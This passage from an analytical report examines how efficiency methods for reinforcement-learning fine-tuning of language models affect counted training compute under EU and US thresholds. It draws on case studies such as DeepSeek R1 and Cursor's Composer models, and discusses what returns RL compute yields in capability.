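Skipping could also save more compute on agentic tasks than in mathematics. If the model completes a task once in a hundred attempts and there is no partial credit, all the rollouts fail in 92% of groups of eight. Each failure uses a lot of compute when rollouts are long and include many tool calls.

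There is little evidence on whether the savings reported for mathematics carry over to interactive tasks. Of the 29 methods with a measured algorithmic saving, Gholipour and colleagues found only six that their developers had tested on such tasks. One of these, Selective Rollout, stops a whole group of attempts partway through once they have become too similar. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it shortened training by 10.7% and raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. With TRACE, which divides rollouts among the turns of a conversation, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points higher on questions that require several steps of research, using the same amount of sampling. Neither result is close to the two- to sixfold savings that researchers report for mathematics, although the methods and measures differ.

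Two more of the six, FlashREINFORCE and SAO, do not use groups. They generate one rollout per prompt and compare its reward with the batch average or with a second model's prediction. A developer who switches to such a method has no uninformative groups to skip, so GRESO and KGPS in their present form no longer save work.

None of the prompt filters for which the survey lists a model size were tested above 32 billion parameters, whereas researchers have tested system savings on models with 405 and 560 billion. A larger model may start with a higher success rate on the usual mathematics problems, which would waste more rollouts, but its developer can also afford to collect harder problems.

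The ByteDance researchers complained in *DAPO* that leading companies conceal how they train their reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell how many uninformative groups those companies still generate. If the companies already filter their prompts, the published factors overstate how much work they could still save. A small developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model with public software works under conditions much closer to those of the published experiments, and critics of compute thresholds worry most about this kind of developer.

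### An experiment that would settle the size of the saving

Gholipour and colleagues propose comparing methods by C(q), the number of chip-hours a training run takes on the same hardware to first reach quality q, such as a certain score on problems kept out of training. This captures both kinds of saving, because faster generation reduces the hours per step and better prompts reduce the number of steps or the work in each. A method that never reaches q saves nothing, however few rollouts it uses. They would also report C(q) for several values of q, since a method can be ahead early in a run and fall behind later. For example, a filter that favours problems of medium difficulty might fall behind if the model eventually needs the hard ones. DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, is their clearest example of a result in this form.

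The decisive experiment would apply this measure to a base model with well over 100 billion parameters and to agentic tasks such as software engineering. It would compare plain GRPO, dynamic sampling, a filter such as GRESO or KGPS, and a control that skips the same number of prompts at random. Another run would combine the filter with replay to test how much of each saving remained. The researchers would start every run from the same base model and repeat it with different random seeds. They would include the compute used for discarded groups and for the predictor, and would record FLOP as well as chip-hours because the laws measure compute in operations.

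Such an experiment would be expensive, which may be why nobody has published one. The comparison with plain GRPO would matter most for compute rules. If the filter reached the target with a third of the compute plain GRPO needs, critics could cite a threefold saving at a fixed level of capability. If it beat dynamic sampling but not plain GRPO, much of the published saving would consist of rollouts that plain GRPO never generates.

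## How far the savings lower a model's counted training compute

Researchers who make RL fine-tuning more efficient usually report the hours or rollouts they saved, but the laws measure training compute in operations. A method that needs a third of the rollouts may still use well over half the operations, and a method that only runs faster may save none. Pre-training operations count towards the same total, and more efficient RL does not reduce them, so the total falls by a smaller percentage than the RL compute does.

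### Why hours and operations differ

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, measured the share of training time spent on rollouts for models with 32 billion parameters. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the share was 84% in a run on code and 91% in a run on mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it passed 95%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, put the share at up to 70%.

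Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so rollouts account for only a quarter of the arithmetic if the software trains once on every token. Rollouts took 91% of the time in the mathematics run, so the chips would have done the other three-quarters of the arithmetic in the remaining 9%, at about 30 times as many operations per hour as during rollouts.

Most of the difference comes from memory. To generate one token, a chip must read every parameter from memory, but it performs only two operations with each. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a parameter normally occupies two bytes, so a chip generating a single rollout spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Generating many rollouts at once helps because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. But every rollout also has its own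 cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must read again for each new token. During an update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens for each reading of the parameters.

Chips also sit idle while others finish their rollouts. Rollouts in a batch vary greatly in length, and the update normally starts only when the longest one ends. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout stage.

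### Faster systems and the FLOP count

A developer can remove this waiting without reducing the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues' scheduler groups rollouts of similar length, which cut idle time from 74% to under 6%. If those are shares of chip time, the same work would finish about 3.6 times faster with the same number of operations. In its strictest mode, the scheduler also discards unfinished rollouts and restarts them, which adds operations. But the method did save some arithmetic, because a model learning logic puzzles reached the same score with 41% fewer samples.

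Asynchronous systems let some chips generate rollouts while others update the model. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues lists LlamaRL, which made a training step 10.7 times faster for a model with 405 billion parameters on 1,024 H100s. The speedup came from overlapping these stages, so the FLOP count would have changed little. Asynchronous training can even raise the count. AReaL, a system described by He and colleagues, discards rollouts once they are too old and recomputes the cache of every unfinished rollout when new parameters arrive. Recomputing the cache for 8,000 tokens takes about as many operations as generating them did, though far less time.

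Speculative decoding also trades extra operations for speed. The software guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one forward pass. He et al. take the guesses from the model's earlier answers to the same prompt, and could reuse 75% to 95% of the tokens in those answers. If the software proposes eight tokens, and the model accepts the first six and adds one of its own, the model processes nine tokens to produce seven. That takes 29% more operations than generating the seven one at a time, but the model reads its parameters once instead of seven times. Their complete system, which also schedules rollouts better, ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones.

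Counting generated tokens can also overstate the savings. SPEC-RL generated 66% fewer tokens by reusing old answers, but the model still has to check each old answer in a forward pass. If the old and new answers are both 100 tokens long, the check takes 200 FLOP per parameter and generating the 34 new tokens takes 68, for a total of 268, compared with 200 for generating the whole answer from scratch.

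These methods make RL affordable for more developers, but they do not help a developer stay below a compute threshold, because the developer must still count every operation. They can distort the count if the developer estimates it with the European Commission's hardware method, which depends on the share of peak speed the chips reached. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a share of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL, but their appendix gives 1% to 10% for RL.

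A provider that assumed 25% utilisation for an RL run that reached 10% would overstate its operations by a factor of 2.5, far outside the Commission's tolerance of 30%. Understating operations is more convenient for the provider, and it can happen when a faster system halves the hours. If the provider keeps using the old utilisation figure, its estimate halves even though the chips performed just as many operations. Estimating from the number of tokens avoids both errors.

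### What skipping rollouts saves

Algorithmic savings do reduce the count, though usually by less than the headline factor. As an illustration, suppose a developer uses dynamic sampling and generates 3.35 rollouts for each one it trains on. If all rollouts are equally long, the cost per parameter for each token used is

2 × 3.35 + 6 = 12.7 FLOP.

With a perfect filter, the developer would generate only the rollouts it uses, and generating and training on them would take 2 + 6 = 8 FLOP. The number of rollouts falls 3.35-fold, but the number of operations falls only about 1.6-fold because the developer still has to train on the same tokens. The filter would cut operations threefold only if the developer had previously generated nine rollouts for every one it used.

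The figure of 3.35 comes from *Act Only When It Pays*, where it is the ratio of rollouts generated by dynamic sampling to those generated by GRESO, not a measure of how many rollouts either method wastes. The paper's settings allow a closer estimate. A full run had 1,000 training steps, each using 256 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 2.05 million rollouts. In the experiment with the 3.35-fold reduction, dynamic sampling generated 11.4 million rollouts and GRESO 3.4 million, or about 5.6 and 1.7 for each rollout used. GRESO therefore lowers the compute from 17.1 to 9.3 FLOP, a factor of 1.8.

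In the experiment where GRESO halved training time, it made a smaller cut in rollouts, from 13.1 million to 6.3 million. The same calculation gives a 1.5-fold saving in FLOP. Training time fell more than FLOP because the filter reduced generation, the slowest part of the run per operation.

Both estimates assume that the rollout counts cover all 1,000 steps, but the counts stop at the best checkpoint, which may have come earlier. If it came at step 500 in both runs of the first experiment, the model had trained on half as many rollouts as assumed, generation made up a larger share of the compute, and the saving was 2.2-fold.

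The illustration also leaves out several kinds of computation:

- Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more operations as the text grows. It raises the cost of generation and of updates in about the same proportion, so the factor of 1.6 survives if all rollouts are equally long. If the discarded ones tend to be longer, skipping them saves more.
- Some developers run each rollout through a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before RL, to limit how far training moves the model. If they do this only for the rollouts they keep, it adds 2 FLOP to both costs and the saving drops to about 1.5-fold.
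- A reward model has to score every rollout before the developer knows which groups to discard. If it is as large as the model in training, the costs become 19.4 and 10 FLOP and the saving rises to 1.9-fold. This matters only where no program can check the answers, and only if the law counts scoring.

Plain GRPO can waste more compute than dynamic sampling, because the software may also run the update on uninformative groups. Training then takes 8 × 3.35 = 26.8 FLOP for each informative token, and a perfect filter reduces this by the full factor of 3.35. But three-quarters of that saving comes from skipping the update on rollouts whose advantage is zero, which requires no prediction and which a competent developer probably does already.

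Shortening rollouts saves more compute than avoiding rollouts that would be discarded. Not generating a token saves 8 FLOP per parameter if the developer would have trained on it, but only 2 if the software would have discarded it. DeepScaleR first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later to 24,000. Gholipour and colleagues list about 18 times lower compute for it and a rise in its AIME 2024 score from 28.8 to 43.1. This is a single small model, but it shows that a reduction much larger than threefold is possible in some settings.

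### From the RL run to the whole model

The law counts pre-training and RL together. If RL makes up a share s of the total and a new method divides RL compute by k, the new total is

1 − s + s / k

times the old one. The table gives the resulting fall in the total for the 1.6-fold saving in the illustration, for a threefold saving, and for the limiting case in which RL costs nothing.

| RL compute compared with pre-training | RL's share of the total | Fall if RL takes 1.6 times fewer FLOP | Fall if RL takes 3 times fewer FLOP | Fall if RL costs nothing |
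|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 9% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| A fifth | 17% | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 19% | 33% | 50% |
| Four times as much | 80% | 30% | 53% | 80% |

A model might be trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally between pre-training and RL. A threefold saving would reduce the RL half from 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 and the total to 8 × 10^25, below the American threshold. A 1.6-fold saving would reduce the total to about 9.8 × 10^25, so close to the threshold that an error in the estimate could change whether the law applies.

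RL savings can bring a model below a compute threshold only if the model is already near it. When RL is half of total training compute, a threefold saving on RL is enough only if the original total was less than 1.5 times the threshold. The limit is about 2.1 times the threshold when RL's share is 80%, and 1.06 times when it is 9%. A model whose pre-training alone exceeds the threshold stays above it however little compute RL uses. RL savings can cut total compute tenfold only if RL makes up more than 90% of it.

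A developer may also save a lot of money without lowering any model's counted training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. Much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Cheaper RL also reduces the cost of such experiments, but most of the compute they use isn't counted in the released model's total.

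### How large RL's share is

The size of the reduction therefore depends on s, which developers of the leading models rarely disclose. The two early cases from Epoch AI and its co-authors, o1-high (under a tenth of pre-training compute) and R1-Zero (about a fifth), are near the top of the table.

These figures probably went out of date quickly. At the growth rates that the same writers estimated, RL compute that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would have matched it after roughly four to seven months. Growth at that rate cannot last, because once RL takes most of a developer's compute, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips. The estimate makes it plausible that RL accounts for a large share of later models' training compute, but a figure from the developer would be better evidence.

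xAI came closest to providing one for a leading general-purpose model. It said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A news summary, TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), reports that the company spent equal compute on RL and pre-training.

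Equal compute could instead mean equal chip-hours rather than equal operations. If the chips reached 25% of their peak speed in pre-training and 10% in RL, equal hours would make RL 29% of the operations instead of 50%. A threefold saving would then lower the total by 19%, not 33%. With Denain and Wu's main ranges, RL could be from 12.5% to 57% of the operations. They made those assumptions for Nvidia H800s, which have slower connections than the H100s xAI used, so Grok 4's true figures may differ.

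Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, but warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. At peak speed, those hours would amount to about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Each ten percentage points of average utilisation therefore adds 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the total, which is nearly the American threshold.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has disclosed the largest share of training compute used for post-training. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor announced in early 2026 that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had taken more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor had scaled RL up 20-fold from Composer 1, which used the same base model. If almost all the post-training was RL, RL compute rose from about a twentieth of pre-training compute to roughly the same amount from one version to the next.

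Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of that later model's total compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That share includes continued pre-training on code, so RL alone accounts for less. If it were all RL, cutting RL compute to a third would reduce the total by 57%. If RL made up 60 of the 85 percentage points, the reduction would be 40%.

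Cursor's percentages are good evidence that RL can account for most of the training when a company specialises somebody else's base model. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose models from leading laboratories, which also do the pre-training themselves. Cursor has an interest in showing how much of Composer is its own work, and it does not specify whether the percentages refer to operations, chip-hours or money.

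Filtering may also save Cursor less than the published experiments suggest. Cursor writes that its model came to solve most of the training problems during RL, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Selecting and creating harder problems already removes some of the waste that GRESO targets, and Cursor may have to count part of the compute used to create the tasks toward the model's training compute.

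OpenAI's GPT-5 shows another way RL can lower a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop between the two models partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training, which brought better returns at the margin. OpenAI also could not readily scale post-training up to GPT-4.5's level of compute at the time. Moving effort from pre-training to RL can reduce the total by more than any rollout filter, because it cuts pre-training compute, which RL savings do not affect.

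On this evidence, RL probably accounts for between a tenth and a half of the training operations in the general-purpose models for which outsiders have any figures. Cutting RL's operations to a third would lower these models' total training compute by 6% to 33%. RL's share may be larger in models from late 2026, but their developers have not published it.

### The European one-third rule

More efficient RL has a greater effect under the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify another company's model, because the compute counted for the modification excludes the original model's pre-training. If the modification consists only of RL, a threefold cut in RL FLOP reduces the counted compute threefold.

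Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and becomes a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than 10^24 FLOP. An RL run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would make it a provider. A threefold saving would cut the run to about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, below the threshold, but the 1.6-fold saving from the illustration would cut it only to about 1.26 × 10^24, and the company would still be a provider. Treating a 3.35-fold drop in rollouts as an equal drop in FLOP would wrongly put the run below the threshold.

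If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models, as Slaughter and May explain. For the model in the example, this fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-thirtieth of the threshold for a company that knows the original model's compute. Even with the threefold saving, the run would use 20 times the fallback threshold.

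For models without systemic risk, the Commission's narrower measure may exclude generating rollouts. Skipping rollouts would then not lower the counted compute, which would be 6 FLOP per parameter for each token used, with or without the filter. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the included activities, which supports counting rollouts.

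If Cursor's percentages refer to operations, Composer 2.5 is far above the one-third threshold. An 85% share means the additional training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base model, or 17 times the threshold. Even if all of it had been RL and a new method had cut its compute to a third, it would still have been nearly six times the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the threshold, but judging by Cursor's figures, specialised coding models already appear to do so.

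Exceeding the compute threshold has modest consequences for most companies, because the European Commission requires them to document only their modification and the new training data, not the entire model.

### What developers would need to disclose

Outsiders could calculate an RL run's FLOP from the number of tokens the model generated, how many of them the developer trained on and how often, and the number of parameters the model uses per token. They would also need the size of any reference or reward model and the number of tokens it processed. They would not need to know which chips the developer used or how efficiently it used them. With the same figures for pre-training, they could also calculate RL's share of the total.

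xAI could remove much of the uncertainty about Grok 4 by stating whether it compared operations or chip-hours. Cursor could split its 85% into continued pre-training and RL. To show how much a new method saves, a developer would have to publish the figures for two runs from the same base model, one with the method and one without, both up to the same score. Companies may regard some of these numbers as trade secrets, especially how many rollouts they discard. The European Commission has the power to request information from providers, so it could obtain the figures without making them public.

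## How much capability a cheap reinforcement-learning run can add

A developer that finds a cheaper way to do RL can reach the same score for less money, or spend its whole budget and get a better model. Which option is worth more depends on how close the run already is to the best score that its base model and training method can reach, because extra compute adds almost nothing near that limit.

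### The curve of score against compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise during RL. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. After every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. Its average success rate rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. They fitted the curve

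R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of RL and R_0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.8, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. To reach 0.6, it must make two-thirds of its possible gain, which takes 20,000 GPU-hours. If a better method halves C_mid, the developer can reach 0.6 in 10,000 hours, or use the original 20,000 and reach 0.68. The table also includes a smaller and a larger budget and, for comparison, a method that raises the ceiling to 0.9 without changing C_mid.

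| Method | Score after 2,000 hours | After 20,000 hours | After 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| C_mid halved | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Ceiling raised to 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Halving C_mid adds seven or eight percentage points at the two smaller budgets and less than two at the largest. If two developers train the same base model on the same problems, a faster method therefore helps the one with less compute catch up. In RL, large developers gain at least as much from better methods as small ones only if they also raise their ceiling, for example with a better base model or harder problems. Defenders of thresholds assume that large developers do gain at least as much (the performance effect).

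The curve predicts well within a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. Based on three repeats of a shorter run, the margin of error for the ceiling is about 0.02. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve is weak evidence about other abilities, although scores on AIME 2024 rose too. Compute is also measured in GPU-hours, not FLOP, which means it includes time when chips sit idle, and one of the clearest gains in speed came from reducing that idle time.

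### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. In other tests, longer rollouts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The method of scaling the advantages made little difference.

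They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For instance, reverting to DAPO's loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. Several of these choices probably fix the same instability, so a developer can omit any one of them if the others are in place.

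The results for skipping prompts are mixed in the same way. ScaleRL permanently drops any prompt that the model has solved at least 90% of the time. This raised the ceiling in the first round of tests, but the paper's abstract lists the choice of prompts among the factors that mainly affect speed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review, also classes sampling and prompt order as factors in speed, and training data, scoring quality, context length and model architecture as factors that can move the ceiling. If that is right, skipping uninformative rollouts gets a developer to a base model's ceiling sooner but does little to raise it.

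A small developer that downloads open-weight models could save more RL compute by switching to a better base model than by using any of the prompt filters. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. The comparison leaves out the cost of pre-training each model, but the small developer doesn't pay for that either.

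Before training Composer 2, a coding model from March 2026, Cursor tested how much the base model matters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each through supervised fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which measured RL compute in FLOP, found a similar pattern. Pre-training loss predicted a model's score after a lot of RL better than it predicted the score before RL. In models with 20 million parameters, it also predicted the ceiling on the score, but the data for larger models were too sparse to estimate a ceiling.

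Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how a developer should divide a fixed number of rollouts, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three base models. The total is

C = B_p × n × M,

where B_p is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, 256,000 rollouts are enough for 1,000 updates with eight rollouts per problem, or 125 updates with 64. Small values of n gave faster progress at first but levelled off early, so the best n rose with the budget. It didn't rise forever. Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem and found nothing better than 512. They expected such a limit for a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, because extra compute cannot make up indefinitely for a lack of new data. A developer that makes rollouts very cheap will therefore run out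 of useful problems at some point, as Cursor nearly did when its model came to solve most of them.

### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from Ord's late-2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* It uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for RL compute and one for deployment compute. On AIME, 100 times as much deployment compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with this. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early in o1's training to the end of o3's.

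This works out to about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute. A developer that cuts the compute RL needs to a third and uses the saved compute for more RL would gain about seven points on AIME. The 1.6-fold saving in FLOP from the earlier prompt-filter example would add about three points.

Ord also argues that RL helps mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built on. When both wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which users pay for with every question.

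Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one step in the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each of those steps used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord cites estimates that a 100-fold increase in pre-training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in deployment compute, then doubles the number of zeros to convert deployment compute into RL compute. His estimate is much less certain than the comparison of the two charts, because it combines two rough conversions and extends them far beyond the data. One of the estimates he cites comes from a study of board games.

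Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first, because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, but its total training compute was only about 9% higher. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

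Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely with longer reasoning but disputes how bad the returns are. Ord read his slopes off a few points on company charts, and better methods can change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) goes further, saying that major capability gains are coming from increases in RL compute.

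Reasoning has also become cheaper since Ord's charts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the price of that result fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that, across tasks, the price of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year. It warns that this may overstate the improvement, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

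Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is useful to compare with Composer 2 because both started from the same open-weight checkpoint. On the same version of Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% and Composer 2 scored 52.2%. Further training could therefore still produce large gains after RL had become a major expense. The 11-point gain can't be attributed to compute alone, because Cursor also changed its methods and tasks. The training was also expensive, so the result is compatible with Ord's view that the *cheap* gains were ending.

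Unlike OpenAI, a small developer may start with a base model that has had little or no RL. The first few tenfold increases in RL compute would then cost it very little.

### What a modest budget has bought

DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, R1 took another 41,000, and creating supervised training data took 5,000. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the three together cost $294,000. DeepSeek ran the two RL stages on 512 chips in under 12 days.

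These figures exclude the cost of the base model, V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives as about $6 million. They also exclude preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek mentions two other approaches that failed. Someone who downloads the base model and repeats the published recipe can skip most of that work.

R1-Zero's RL took less than 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training, so the estimate in Epoch AI's joint article with the DeepMind newsletter, about a fifth of the pre-training compute, is too high. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, V3's pre-training needed about 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.7 million for its 14.8 trillion. Measured in operations, the RL was probably an even smaller fraction of pre-training, between 0.5% and 2% if the chips reached 5%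 to 20% of their peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for RL.

This makes R1 a better example for critics of compute thresholds than they realised. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and R1's RL barely changed that total. The one-third rule also would not apply to a company that downloaded V3 and repeated the work, because even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed for all 147,000 hours, they would have used only about 16% of V3's pre-training compute.

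R1's improvement was large but uneven. The table compares R1 with the chatbot version of V3 that DeepSeek released, which had its own post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, as a percentile of human competitors | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
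| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| C-SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1 improved most on mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain in software engineering to a shortage of RL training data. Part of the improvement came from supervised examples, but R1-Zero, which was fine-tuned with RL alone, scored 77.9% on AIME.

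In another essay, Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord suggests why such gains are narrow. In pre-training, a model can learn up to 16 bits of information from each token at first, and about three bits by the end. In RL with pass-or-fail rewards, it learns at most one bit from a whole rollout, which may run to 10,000 tokens or, for long agentic tasks, a million. Ord hypothesizes that this is enough for a model to become very good at the skills a developer chooses to train, but not to gain the breadth that pre-training gives. These bit counts are upper limits, however, and partial credit can provide more bits. A bit indicating whether the model solved a problem may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web comment. R1's scores fit the hypothesis only loosely, because the model also improved on science questions.

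DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was much cheaper than R1. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using 3,800 A100-hours at a cost of $4,500. The chips could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, less than a two-thousandth of the European threshold. The model scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

The widely quoted 18-fold saving compares those 3,800 hours with the at least 70,000 that the team estimated it would need to copy DeepSeek's procedure on a model of this size. Nobody ran the longer version to see what score it would reach. DeepScaleR also started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. The RL run itself added 14 points on AIME and between 4 and 11 on four other sets of mathematics problems. Luo and colleagues give no results outside mathematics, so their 1.5-billion-parameter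 model, which beats o1-preview on AIME, may still be far behind it in most other respects.

The strongest comparable result from 2026 comes from Cursor's Composer 2.5. Cursor reports that the model scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests software repairs in several programming languages, against 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but well behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis placed Composer 2.5 third among coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

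A company can thus bring an open-weight model close to the best models in one commercially important field, but Cursor did not do it cheaply, since most of Composer 2.5's compute went into the additional training. Cursor also specialised the model completely in coding and trained it inside the same software its customers use. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, which suggests it no longer expects the old base model to be enough.

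A cheap run can also fail. DeepSeek first tried RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. However, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME after RL, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A small model seems to need good preparation before RL can help it much.

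### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and co-authors argued for the second view in 2025, and it has since become common. On this view, RL mainly makes the model more likely to follow lines of reasoning that already lead it to correct answers, and may make its reasoning less varied.

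To test this, researchers let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and RL raises this to 60%. With 100 attempts, the base model has an 87% chance of solving it at least once and the trained model is almost certain to, so most of the difference disappears. If RL also makes the model's answers less varied, the base model may even solve more problems in a set when both models get many attempts at each.

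Others have found that RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. According to Khatri and colleagues, a project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. The trained model rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best result from several attempts both rose throughout RL.

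Cheng and colleagues found signs of both effects. Extra rollouts mostly made the model more consistent on problems that the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts. On problems that the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, extra rollouts helped it find rare successes, and the trained model could then solve more of these problems at least once.

None of these results proves that RL enabled a model to solve a problem it could not solve before. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 2% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts goes from 28% to 81%. That looks like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem. Even a model that fails 16 times in a row may succeed on the hundredth attempt. To tell whether RL added an ability or made an existing one more reliable, researchers would have to give the base model thousands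 of attempts at each problem.

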